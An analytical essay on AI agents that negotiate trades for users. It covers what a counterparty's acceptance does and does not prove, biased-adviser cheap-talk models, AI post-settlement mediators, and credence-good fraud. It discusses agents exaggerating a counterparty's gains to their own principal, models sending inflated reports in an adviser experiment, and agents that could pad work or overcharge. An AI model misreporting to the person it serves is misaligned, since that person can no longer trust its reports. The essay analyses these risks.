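The delegate's instruction to propose only trades that are profitable at its user's own values rules out buying chips to resell, which is how dealers make money. Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20, a second at $0.30 and a third at $0.90, while a green chip is worth $0.50 to all of them. A dealer in the first player's seat would give four greens for five of the second player's blues, then sell those blues to the third player for seven greens. The second player would gain $0.50, the third $1.00 and the dealer $1.50. A delegate following its instruction would never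 propose the first trade, because it would give up $2.00 in greens for blues that its user values at only $1.00. It could improve trades between its user and another player, but it couldn't buy from one player to supply another, which is the service that gives market makers their name.

"Broker" comes closer, because the delegate acts for another person and trades that person's goods, but brokers usually also find the other party and earn money when a deal closes. The software had already grouped the three players, and the delegate earned nothing. "Proposer" describes what the delegate did without implying that it was neutral between the players or made money in a known way. "Broker" would be the better word for commercial agents that find the other party and charge for a completed deal, and their users would have the usual reasons to ask about the commission.

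### What a known source of profit tells the other side

People who trade with a market maker know that it wants to earn the spread, and they can see both prices, so they don't need to believe it is generous. A customer who pays 102 when the bid is 98 can tell that the market maker's estimate of the value is probably near 100 and that the trade is costing her about 2.

Ben has much less information. From the agent's single offer of six of her reds for five greens, he can infer only that a red chip is worth less to Ana than five-sixths of a green one, assuming that the agent is serving her. If the agent had also offered six of her greens for ten reds, which would gain Ana 0.20, Ben could infer that a red chip was worth more to her than three-fifths of a green one. The second offer would help him judge the first, but it would also help him bargain, so a loyal agent has a reason not to make it.

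A dealer's past prices also give evidence of what the spread pays for. Glosten and Milgrom show that when a spread covers the dealer's costs or profits, prices tend to bounce back after each trade, as customers alternately buy at the higher price and sell at the lower. Prices don't have this tendency when the spread only makes up for losses to informed traders. An outsider with a long enough price record, and some idea of how much news arrived between trades, can therefore estimate how much of the spread is the dealer's own margin, which nobody can do from one private offer by an agent.

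Even a good offer is hard to accept when the motive behind it is unknown. The share in the earlier example is worth 110 or 90, and a buyer may have a use for it that adds 5 to its value for her. Someone offers to sell it to her at 102. If the seller is an ordinary dealer who doesn't know the value, the share is worth 105 to her on average, and she gains 3. If the seller knows the value and sells only when the share is bad, it is worth 95 to her, and she loses 7. She should accept only if she thinks there is at most a 30% chance that the seller knows the value, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. At 40% she should refuse, and if the seller was in fact the ordinary dealer, she misses an average gain of 3 and the dealer misses one of 2.

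She can't decide without some estimate of that chance. Glosten and Milgrom assume that the dealer knows how common informed customers are, which is reasonable for someone who serves hundreds of customers a day. People who receive offers from AI agents have no comparable experience. Ana has the same problem with her own agent whenever it knows more than she does about what she is buying.

Hadfield and Koh consider markets where many people rely on agents whose aims don't quite match their own. If each agent makes its own random mistakes, these largely cancel out in a big market, and prices still reflect what people want. But the mistakes don't cancel out if the agents all lean towards the same marketplace, or if a third party has manipulated them. Someone watching prices could then mistake the agents' shared bias for information about what things are worth, and the trades would move prices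 away from true values.

The players in the chip game didn't have to judge an AI's motives, because nobody told them which offers came from an AI. Zhu and colleagues write that the other players therefore believed they were trading with cooperative people, and that any benefit to them might disappear if they knew about the AI and became defensive. An honest agent can't remove that suspicion just by declaring its aims, because a dishonest one could make the same declaration just as easily.

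## What a counterparty's acceptance proves

Ben's acceptance gives Ana better evidence than a declaration from her agent, because Ben loses by accepting a bad offer. If he prefers green, he loses 0.70 by taking six reds for five greens and loses nothing by refusing. So if he accepts, he probably prefers red, and Ana can work this out without seeing his values. The full argument has five premises.

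1. Ben knows how much he values what he would give up and what he would receive.
2. Nobody has misled him about the terms.
3. He can refuse, and refusing would not leave him worse off than if nobody had made the offer.
4. He accepts a deal only if it leaves him better off by his own values.
5. He accepted this one.

If all of these are true, the deal benefits Ben. Ana can check her own gain, so she then knows it benefits both of them. To be a Pareto improvement, the deal must also leave nobody outside it worse off.

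The rules of the chip game guaranteed most of these premises, but in other settings any of them can be false, and Ana will still see only that Ben agreed.

### Goods that Ben has never owned

People have to guess the value of something they have never owned. Suppose a red chip would turn out to be worth 0.40 to Ben and a green one is worth 0.50, so he would lose 0.10 by accepting the offer. An agent makes this offer to a hundred people in his position. Half guess that a red chip is worth 0.30 and half guess 0.50, so the average guess is correct. Those who guess 0.30 refuse, while the others accept because they expect to gain 0.50, and each loses 0.10.

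The agent need not have deceived anyone, because the people who accepted the offer were the ones who had guessed too high. An agent that learned from experience which offers people accept could make this worse, since it would tend to settle on goods that people overvalue.

Values can also shift during bargaining. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played an online seller quarrelling with a customer over a basketball jersey. Each seller first divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two bad reviews the sides had posted about each other, and apologies. Bonuses depended on winning the issues they had marked as important, so they had a reason to answer carefully. When they ranked the issues again afterwards, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. A seller could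 therefore accept a deal that served her priorities at the start of the dispute but not at the end.

Misunderstood terms have a similar effect. If Ben overlooks a $4.00 handling charge in the contract, he accepts because he expects to gain $3.40, but he loses $0.60.

### Threats and the choice of baseline

A threat can make a bad deal worth accepting. Suppose Ben prefers green, and Ana's agent threatens to post a false complaint that would cost him 1.00 if he refuses to trade. He would lose only 0.70 on the trade, so he accepts. He is 0.30 better off than if the agent had carried out the threat, but 0.70 worse off than if it had never contacted him. Whether "both sides gained" depends on which of these two outcomes the agent compares the trade with.

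The dispute over the jersey is a milder case of the problem. If both sides take down their reviews, both are better off than when the talks began, but they have only undone the harm they did to each other. A trader who routinely posted bad reviews and then negotiated their removal could point to a long record of deals that everyone had accepted.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose Ana buys from Ben every month, and her agent tells him that she will go elsewhere unless he cuts his price. Ben will be worse off than last month whatever he does. Most people would call this ordinary bargaining, because Ana has no duty to keep buying from him. If she had signed a yearlong contract to buy from him, the same message would be a threat to break it.

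A reasonable baseline is therefore what Ben would have if he and Ana made no new deal and she kept to her existing duties, including the duty not to lie about him. Ben's acceptance can't show that Ana's agent respected this baseline, so she would have to read the agent's messages to him to find out.

### When another agent accepts for Ben

If Ben has an agent too, it may have accepted the offer by mistake. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts that each set a quantity and a payment. They gave the agents the production cost, the retail price and the formulas for their profits, and told them to reject any offer that would lose them money. To check an offer, a seller only had to multiply the unit cost by the quantity and compare the result with the payment. At a cost of $30 a unit, for example, supplying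 80 units for $2,000 loses $400.

Even so, the weakest models from the three companies accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group, which included GPT-5.2, never did. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found agents overspending or agreeing to unreasonable deals on behalf of shoppers and merchants.

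Mistaken acceptances matter most when good offers are rare. Ana's agent thinks there is a one in five chance that Ben prefers red. Suppose Ben's agent accepts every offer that benefits him and, by mistake, a fifth of those that don't. In 100 such cases, Ben prefers red in 20, and his agent accepts them all. He prefers green in the other 80, and his agent accepts 16 of them. Of the 36 acceptances, 16 (44%) are deals that harm him. With a 1% error rate, the share would be about 4%. Ana would therefore need to know roughly how reliable Ben's agent is before she could infer much from its acceptance. Liang and Xu's 19.2% doesn't give the error rate directly, because it is a share of all negotiations, not of losing offers.

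Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models automatically check the profit before the agent can accept an offer. This works for a supply contract, where a formula gives the profit. It would help Ben less, because his agent could run the check only on its own estimate of what he values.

### People outside the deal

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies long sequences of deals in which every participant must gain. Only people whose holdings change need to consent to a deal. This rule does no harm in the model because each person's welfare depends only on what she holds, not on the trades she might have made next.

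Suppose Cara, a third player, has ten red chips. She values red at 0.40 and green at 0.90, and she plans to offer Ben all her reds for his ten greens. If Ben prefers red, each of them would gain 5.00. Ana's agent reaches Ben first and trades him six reds for five greens. Cara then swaps five of her reds for his last five greens.

| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Cara's gain | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
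| Ana stays away | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Ana trades first | 1.00 | 5.90 | 2.50 | 9.40 |

Ana and Ben both do better than if Ana had stayed away. Cara does 2.50 worse, and the three of them lose 0.60 in total.

Yet Cara still has everything she started with and has gained something more. If losing an option counted as a loss, hardly any sale would be a Pareto improvement, since whoever buys a house takes that option away from other bidders. Ana might reasonably disregard such ordinary competition, but she has more reason to object to a deal that makes money only by taking it from an outsider.

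Contracts with stipulated damages, a sum agreed in advance for breaking the contract, can work this way. *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2015) reports experiments on such contracts. In an invented example, a supplier can make a part for $50, and a newcomer who can make it for $20 is about to win the sale by charging just under $50. Before that happens, the supplier and the buyer sign a contract under which the buyer will pay the supplier $48 for the part, or $25 in damages if she buys elsewhere.

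The newcomer now has to charge $23 or less to win the buyer's business. At $23, the buyer pays $48 in all and saves nearly $2. The supplier collects $25 without making anything, and the newcomer's profit falls from almost $30 to $3. Both signatories have good reason to accept, but their gains come entirely from the newcomer's lost profit.

### Small gains that use up a larger one

Ben can be right that he gains from each deal in a series and still gain far less than Ana overall. Suppose he prefers red, and Ana's agent offers him one red chip for two greens. He values the red chip at 0.90 and the two greens at 0.80, so he gains 0.10 and accepts. The agent repeats the offer until Ben has no greens left. After these five trades, he has gained 0.50 and Ana has gained 5.50.

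If they had swapped ten reds for ten greens instead, Ben would have gained 5.00 and Ana 3.00. They can't make that trade now. Ana still has five reds that Ben values more than she does, but he has nothing left that she wants.

Endriss and colleagues prove that, without money, a sequence of deals that benefit everyone involved is guaranteed only to reach a point where no further deal could help one person without hurting another. Ana and Ben have reached such a point with a combined gain of 6.00, when 8.00 was possible. They also prove that if people can add cash to their deals, and any deal is open to them, the sequence always ends at the highest possible combined gain. Ben could then buy the last five reds at, say, 0.70 each, which would bring the combined gain to 8.00. His own gain would still be only 1.50, because the purchase would not reverse the earlier trades.

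The condition that any deal is open is also hard to meet. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, one person owns two items that are worth 7 to her as a pair, but only 2 and 3 separately. Another person values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 3. Both would gain if she sold the pair for 7.5. If she sold only one item, she would lose 4 or 5 in value and the other person would gain only 3, so no price would suit both. An agent that tried one item at a time would wrongly conclude that the two had nothing to gain from trading.

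### How the gain is divided

Acceptance does not show how the gain is split. If Ben prefers red, he would give four of his greens for Ana's six reds and take 3.80 of a combined gain of 4.00. He would also give all ten greens for the same six reds, and most of the gain would then go to Ana.

When copies of the same model bargained with each other in Liang and Xu's negotiations, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but how they split the surplus varied widely. Buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone who saw only that the agents had agreed would have missed these differences.

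Instructions about how patient each agent should be accounted for most of the variation in the surplus split that the experiment's design could explain. A principal on the other side of a real deal would not see those instructions. The more capable model also did not always get the better deal. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to buyers running on other companies' models, whereas stronger agents got better terms in Anthropic's Project Deal, a marketplace trial.

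### The right to keep the first deal

In 1985, Howard Raiffa, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, proposed a procedure that gives some of these premises more support, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The two sides first reach a deal. Then, as Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, they look for a better deal before carrying out the first. A third party can help by talking to each side separately and proposing new terms, which replace the first deal only if both sides accept.

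If Ben refuses a new offer, he now keeps the terms he has already agreed to, so Ana can't pressure him by threatening to walk away, and he can't pressure her that way either. Suppose Ben prefers red and they have agreed that he gets six reds for five greens, which gains him 3.40 and her 1.00. Swapping ten for ten would raise these gains to 5.00 and 3.00, so both should accept. Swapping eight reds for ten greens would gain Ana 4.00 but Ben only 3.20, so he can refuse and keep his 3.40.

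The procedure also makes it safer to be frank. Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* gives the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller would hold out for more. Once they have fixed the price, she can mention her deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too.

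In a procurement experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could drive the price down, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterward.

Ben can still lose out by revealing how much he values red chips. Nine reds for ten greens would also be better than the first deal for both sides, giving Ana 3.50 and Ben 4.10. A proposer who favours Ana and knows Ben's valuation can offer nine reds instead of ten, and Ben will probably accept 0.90 less than he could have had. His right to keep the first deal protects what he has already gained, but not his share of any further gains. It also helps him little if the first deal was a mistake, since a deal that improves on it may still be worse for him than no deal.

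Private answers also remove a risk of ordinary bargaining, where offering a compromise both gives up part of the surplus and suggests that more concessions may follow. *Mediation*, by Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics, models a mediator who hears in confidence what each side would accept and announces only an agreement. If the talks fail, neither side learns how far the other would have gone. The model has an equilibrium in which the two sides settle on compromises, provided that people who can't move at all from their preferred terms are not too common.

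### An AI intermediary in the sale of a web domain

Yang and Nyarko tested this procedure with an AI intermediary in January 2026 and published the experiment that December. They recruited 344 people in the United States and paired them to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each participant earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement. Yang and Nyarko stressed in the instructions that the two sides were not competing for the bonus.

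In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes. It could read the agreement and the negotiation chat, but it saw a participant's confidential instructions only if the participant shared them. A second GPT-4.1 agent used both interviews to write a new proposal. Each side saw the new proposal next to the original deal and privately accepted or rejected the proposal. Yang and Nyarko call the system an "Information Fiduciary", although legal scholars disagree about whether fiduciary duties suit digital intermediaries.

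Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, only one side did in nine, and neither did in one. The proposals kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. They added non-price terms, which only 12 of the 75 original agreements had contained. Seventy proposals dealt with the closing date or the method of payment, and 65 with the transfer of the domain and its fees.

The 319 participants who reached an agreement and completed the survey then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

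| Statement | Control | With the intermediary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | +0.74 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | +0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | +0.64 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | +0.35 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | +0.04 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for satisfaction with the agreement ran from 0.38 to 1.11 points.

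Yang and Nyarko infer from the acceptances that the intermediary could "routinely identify Pareto-dominant agreements", meaning Pareto improvements on the original deals. Parts of the design support this inference, since participants answered in private and could refuse and keep a deal they had already made. The price also almost never changed, so the intermediary was not simply shifting money from one side to the other.

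There is less reason to think participants knew what the new terms were worth to them. The instructions included a bonus for a good agreement but no formula for scoring one, so a seller could only guess whether faster payment was worth the trouble of helping with the transfer. The domain was fictional, so nobody later learned what the terms were worth by doing the work or paying the fees. Some terms may also have helped one side at the other's expense. For example, a clause that makes the buyer pay a transfer fee saves the seller exactly what it costs the buyer.

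Participants also had a reason to accept without much thought. Before negotiating, the treatment group read that the AI system was there to find "win-win improvements". Of 150 individual participants, 139 accepted. That would be strong evidence if the same people would have refused a proposal that left them slightly worse off, but Yang and Nyarko did not deliberately include any. Without such proposals, nobody can tell careful agreement from a habit of accepting whatever the system suggested.

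The survey can't settle the matter, because the control group had no interview. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, participants may have been more satisfied because of the extra attention, because they thought the researchers hoped for high ratings, or because their offer was labelled "win-win". The rating for clarity hardly changed, which counts against general goodwill as the explanation, since goodwill should have raised all five ratings. But the clarity rating was already above 6 in the control group and had little room to rise. The survey also compares group averages, so it doesn't show that both people in any given pair gained.

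A stronger test would give the control group the same interview and then a proposal that merely restated its deal, and would assign points to every term. Hale and Gratch did score agreements, using the priorities participants had stated. Their AI mediators seemed to do better than inexperienced human ones at finding joint gains when more were available, but the result was only marginally significant.

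Even if the inference holds, it concerns an intermediary that worked for both sides. Ben would have less reason to confide in an agent that works for Ana.

### Why earlier software had fewer takers

Negotiators used this procedure much less when older software offered it. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, built a program that turned each side's priorities into numerical scores. Of the 68 pairs who used it during the negotiation, 29 reached a deal that exploited their different priorities, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who bargained face to face or by email. The program did little after a deal. According to Yang and Nyarko, 14 pairs reached the post-settlement stage with a deal the program could improve for both sides, six of them reopened it, and three ended with a better one.

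A larger study, *Why can't we settle again?* (Gettinger, Filzmoser and Koeszegi, 2016), had a similar result. It examined 163 pairs who had agreed on improvable deals using Inspire, a web-based system. Fifty-two pairs entered the post-settlement stage, and 21 of them improved their deal.

The design of the software explains some of this reluctance. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes how Inspire showed both sides several better packages after a deal. Some packages gave all the new gain to one side, and others divided it between them. To choose one, the two sides had to bargain over the split again.

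They also couldn't update their priorities at that stage, because one side's change might have made the existing deal count as unimprovable and ended the talks without warning. Some of Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said their preferences had changed during the negotiation, so the suggested packages no longer appealed to them.

Declining to reopen a deal can also be sensible. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) found that negotiating can reduce people's motivation to do the work they agreed to. A homeowner who haggles with a landscaper may pay less but get worse work. Yang and Nyarko's participants only had to answer questions for three minutes and then accept or refuse, so they avoided a second round of haggling. That may explain much of the difference in uptake.

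The figures also measure different things. In Gettinger and colleagues' study, the software could check the 21 pairs' improvements (13% of pairs with improvable deals) against both sides' stated priorities. In Yang and Nyarko's study, 65 pairs (87%) accepted proposals that nobody had scored for their value to each side.

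## Claims about the other side's benefit that nobody can check

An agent can call any deal "win-win". When Ana's agent tells her that a trade is good for Ben too, the claim takes no effort to make and commits the agent to nothing, and Ana can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Some cheap talk is still believable. For example, Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that you have no reason to mislead a stranger who asks you the time.

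The agent's claim that a trade is also good for Ben is informative only if the agent would have said something else had the trade been bad for him. Suppose the agent has worked out which colour of chip Ben prefers, but Ana knows only that there is a 20% chance he prefers red, in which case he gains from the trade. If the agent says "this is good for him too" only when it is true, Ana can be certain that Ben gains when she hears it. If the agent is trying to get the trade made regardless of its effect on Ben, it will say the same thing in both cases, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

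### How much a biased adviser can convey

Many agents will fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information an adviser can convey when its interests are close to the listener's but not identical.

Suppose Ben's gain from a trade is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1. The agent knows the amount, but Ana doesn't. She wants an accurate estimate so that she can treat Ben fairly. The agent wants her estimate to be 5 cents too high, perhaps because its training rewarded completed deals. Ana knows about this bias. She and the agent each lose the square of the difference between her estimate and the one they wanted, so large errors hurt much more than small ones. In the model's notation, Ben's gain is the state, which runs from 0 to 1, and the agent's bias, *b*, is 0.05.

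The agent can't credibly give Ana exact figures. If she believed them, it would add 5 cents to each one. She would expect this and subtract 5 cents, so the agent would add 10, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Rough statements can still be believed, because they leave no room for a small exaggeration. Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser in effect reports which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected some steps in the proof and confirmed the theorem.) With a bias of 0.05, at most three ranges are possible.

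| Agent's message | Ben's actual gain | Ana's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 13 cents | 7 cents |
| "Moderate" | 13 to 47 cents | 30 cents |
| "Large" | 47 cents to $1 | 73 cents |

Ana estimates Ben's gain as the middle of the range the agent reports, which is 6.7 cents for "small" and 30 cents for "moderate". If Ben gains 10 cents, the agent wants her to think he gains 15. "Small" would put her estimate about 8 cents below that target and "moderate" would put it 15 cents above, so the agent truthfully says "small". If Ben gains 13.3 cents, the agent wants her to think he gains 18.3, which is halfway between the two estimates. The cut-off falls there because the agent is indifferent between the two messages.

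The same condition applies at each cut-off, so each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 20 cents. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the width of the lowest range, when there are *N* messages, as (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) ÷ *N*. For three messages this is (1 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.133. For four it is (1 − 1.2) ÷ 4 = −0.05, a negative width, which is impossible.

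"Large" covers more than half of all possible gains, so the agent's most favourable message is also its vaguest. Still, the three messages cut Ana's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) from 29 cents to 13. Even this improvement isn't guaranteed, because the model has another equilibrium in which she ignores whatever the agent says and the agent therefore has no reason to choose its words carefully.

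A larger bias allows fewer messages. A bias of 1 cent allows up to seven, and a bias of 12 cents allows only two. With two messages, the cut-off is at 0.5 − 2*b*, which reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. An agent that wants Ana's estimate to be 25 cents or more too high would always send the higher message, so she would learn nothing.

The agent also loses from its own bias. If it could commit to reporting exact figures, Ana's estimates would always be 5 cents below what it wanted. Without that ability, it still loses from the 5-cent gap, and it loses from her errors too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, note that both sides therefore prefer the equilibrium that conveys the most information in this version of the model.

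### When the listener doesn't know the bias

Ana has no figure for her own agent's bias. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that it reports truthfully in the chip trade and a 30% chance that it always says Ben gains. In 100 such trades, Ben gains in 20, and the agent says so every time. He loses in the other 80, but the agent still says he gains in 24 of them. The claim is therefore true in 20 of the 44 cases where the agent makes it, or 45%. For the claim to be more likely true than false, Ana would have to be more than 75% confident that the agent reports truthfully.

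Ana can rely much more on bad news. An agent that always says Ben gains would never report that he loses, so she can believe such a report. Blume and colleagues describe a related result by Morgan and Stocken (2003), whose model leaves the listener unsure of the adviser's bias. In some equilibria, an adviser with no bias can report sufficiently low values exactly.

Ana can rely on a report that Ben would lose from a trade only if she knows which way the agent might be biased. An agent that secretly preferred her to trade with Cara would have a reason to say that Ben loses, and then she couldn't trust what it said about Ben, good or bad.

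Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how AI models behave as biased advisers. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the true state, a bias between 0 and 0.12 and the payoff rule, and asked for a message. The models mostly sent a bare number equal to the state plus their bias, rather than a vague range. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

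On a scale from 0 (messages convey nothing) to 1 (messages convey everything), the models averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The models' average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

Ana could subtract a constant exaggeration if she knew its size. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that Hasani Balyani and colleagues had fitted to messages paired with the true states. Ana would need a similar record of many of her agent's past claims about counterparties' gains, paired with what they really gained. If she knew only that the agent's bias was between 0 and 20 cents, a report of 50 cents could mean any gain from 30 to 50 cents.

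Some of the models could also be strategically vague when prompted. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated one. Vagueness would have lost the models points against this receiver, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose it where it helped them.

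### Why a partisan can be easier to believe

Ana's agent may also tell her that Ben will walk away unless she offers him more. She can't check this either. Kydd argues that whether she should believe it depends on whose side the speaker is on.

Kydd compares two warnings. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade as NATO prepared for a ground invasion, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to back down whether or not Britain meant to fight, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Russia sided with Serbia and had no such reason. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which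 Russia had stopped backing Milosevic by then.

Kydd's less obvious claim is that a neutral mediator has the same problem as Haig. In an invented example, Ana is selling a bicycle. She would gain $30 at her asking price, or $20 if she gave Ben the $10 discount he wants. There is a 20% chance that Ben is firm, meaning he will leave without the discount. Otherwise he is flexible, and there is only a 10% chance that he will leave without it. If Ana refuses, she gains 0.8 × 0.9 × $30 = $21.60 on average, which is more than $20, so without advice she should refuse.

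Now she has an adviser who knows which kind of buyer Ben is.

| What the adviser wants | If Ben is firm, it says | If Ben is flexible, it says | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sale | "He's firm" | "He's firm" | $21.60 |
| A low price for Ben | "He's firm" | "He's firm" | $21.60 |
| What Ana wants | "He's firm" | "He's flexible" | $25.60 |

An adviser that only wants a sale will tell Ana that Ben is firm even when he isn't, because a discount still raises the chance of a sale from 90% to 100%. Ana knows this, so she ignores the advice and refuses the discount, and the sale goes through 72% of the time. If the adviser shares her interests, she can believe it and give the discount when Ben is firm, so the sale goes through more often, 92% of the time, than with an adviser that only wants a sale.

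The adviser can stay honest without being perfectly loyal to Ana. Suppose it cares about her gain but also values a completed sale at an extra *k* dollars. When Ben is flexible, lying costs Ana $7 on average (27 − 20) and raises the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points. The adviser stays honest as long as 0.1*k* is less than 7, which means *k* is less than $70.

For an AI agent, *k* depends on its training, its pay and its assignment. The models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery experiment made softer offers when they were given the other side's limit, though they were bargaining for only one side. If such a model tells Ana to concede, its advice may come from a tendency to settle, even though it works for her.

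If the agent cares only about Ana's money and knows that she would refuse a trade that hurt Ben, it has a reason to say that he gains even if he doesn't. The more single-mindedly it pursues her profit, the less she can believe its assurances about Ben, even though she can more readily believe its advice to make concessions. An agent that also gave weight to her wish not to harm Ben would have less reason to mislead her, but she could rely on this only if she knew that the agent gave weight to that wish.

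Ben should discount anything Ana's agent tells him about how firm she is. By Kydd's argument, he would do better to hear it from an agent of his own.

### What neutral mediators can still do

Kydd assumes that the mediator knows something about each side that the other doesn't. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning 2019) starts from the assumption that mediators usually have no such information. Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied this case in a model of a single confrontation and found that a mediator could achieve nothing that the two sides couldn't achieve by talking directly. Such a mediator is likely to have trouble, according to Kydd, partly because anyone who gains by bluffing the other side also gains by bluffing a mediator who will pass the bluff on.

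An agent that learns about Ben only by asking him is in this position. If Ben says he has other buyers waiting, the agent can only pass on to Ana a claim he had an incentive to make. It could tell her more if it had its own evidence, such as how often similar buyers had walked away.

Even then, partial evidence can do harm. Fanning describes a model by Basak in which an informed mediator publishes a signal about whether a bargainer is committed to a demand. A perfect signal makes bargaining efficient, but a moderately accurate one can leave people worse off than no signal.

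Other work is more favorable to neutral mediators. Fanning reports that Hörner and colleagues (2015) changed Fey and Ramsay's setting slightly and found that mediation outperformed direct talks when the conflict was intense or the sides knew little about each other. Fanning also cites an experiment by Emery and colleagues (1991), who randomly offered mediation to parents in custody disputes. Those parents settled 89% of cases out of court, compared with 28% in a control group. The effect is large, but the settlement rates don't show how the mediators achieved it.

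Fanning's own explanation is that a mediator can help by controlling what each side learns. In Jarque and colleagues' model, for example, the mediator hears each side's answer privately and announces only agreements. In Fanning's model, this procedure fails if the mediator announces every agreement. A flexible bargainer who accepts and hears no announcement then knows that her opponent refused and is probably inflexible. This makes her more willing to give in completely, and an opponent who expects that has no reason to compromise. The procedure can work if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides accepted, because she then learns less about her opponent from hearing nothing.

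Blume and colleagues found a similar benefit from errors in cheap talk. At a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium without errors has two ranges and gives the listener an average loss of 37/1200. If one message in 126 is random, an equilibrium with three ranges lowers the loss to 36/1200. This reduction is tiny, but when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, noise can make communication possible when it otherwise wouldn't be.

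A mediator of this kind doesn't have to persuade anyone that a deal is good for the other side, because each side says for itself whether it benefits. Ana's agent needs more trust when it makes claims about Ben on its own authority.

### Services that the buyer can't judge afterwards

Ana may never learn what Ben gained, or whether her agent could have found her a better trade. Economists call a service like her agent's a credence good, because the buyer finds its value hard to judge even after receiving it. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard examples. Most false claims, by contrast, come to light eventually, as when a faulty car sold as sound breaks down.

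A seller of credence goods can cheat in three ways. A mechanic over-treats by replacing an engine when a new spark plug would do, under-treats by fitting a spark plug when the engine needs replacing, and overcharges by billing for a new engine after fitting a spark plug. A bargaining agent could likewise draw out a simple purchase with needless rounds of haggling, accept the first offer when a better one was within reach, or charge for a search it never made.

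Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) analysed which rules prevent which frauds. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a version of their model with four experts and four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A consumer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.60. Experts compete by posting a whole-number price for each treatment.

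- **With no rules,** a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. It works half the time, so a consumer expects 5 minus that price and will pay at most 3. On average she earns 2 and the expert 1.
- **Under verifiability,** consumers can see which treatment they received, so experts can't overcharge. They still prefer whichever treatment has the larger margin. Prices of 3 and 7 give a margin of 1 on both, which removes the reason to cheat. Consumers who understand this choose such experts and earn 5 on average.
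- **Under liability,** experts must fix the problem, so they can't under-treat. They still charge the higher price every time, but competition pushes it down to 5. Consumers again earn 5.

In theory, the last two rules, verifiability and liability, work equally well. But verifiability relies on consumers to compare margins and work out what the expert will be tempted to do, while under liability they only need to look at the higher price.

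A log of an agent's actions makes some claims about its work verifiable. Ana could see from the log that the agent contacted twelve sellers, and refuse to pay for twenty. But she couldn't tell whether twelve was the right number, or whether the agent had pressed any of them hard enough.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran these markets with people, and Erlei and Meub reproduce their results for competitive markets without liability. With no rules, sellers under-treated 73% of the time and overcharged 79% of the time. Verifiability lowered under-treatment to 53%, and it fell to 36% when buyers could also recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Sellers cheated less than the theory of selfish experts predicts when there were no rules, but more than it predicts under verifiability.

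### The same markets with GPT-5.1 on both sides

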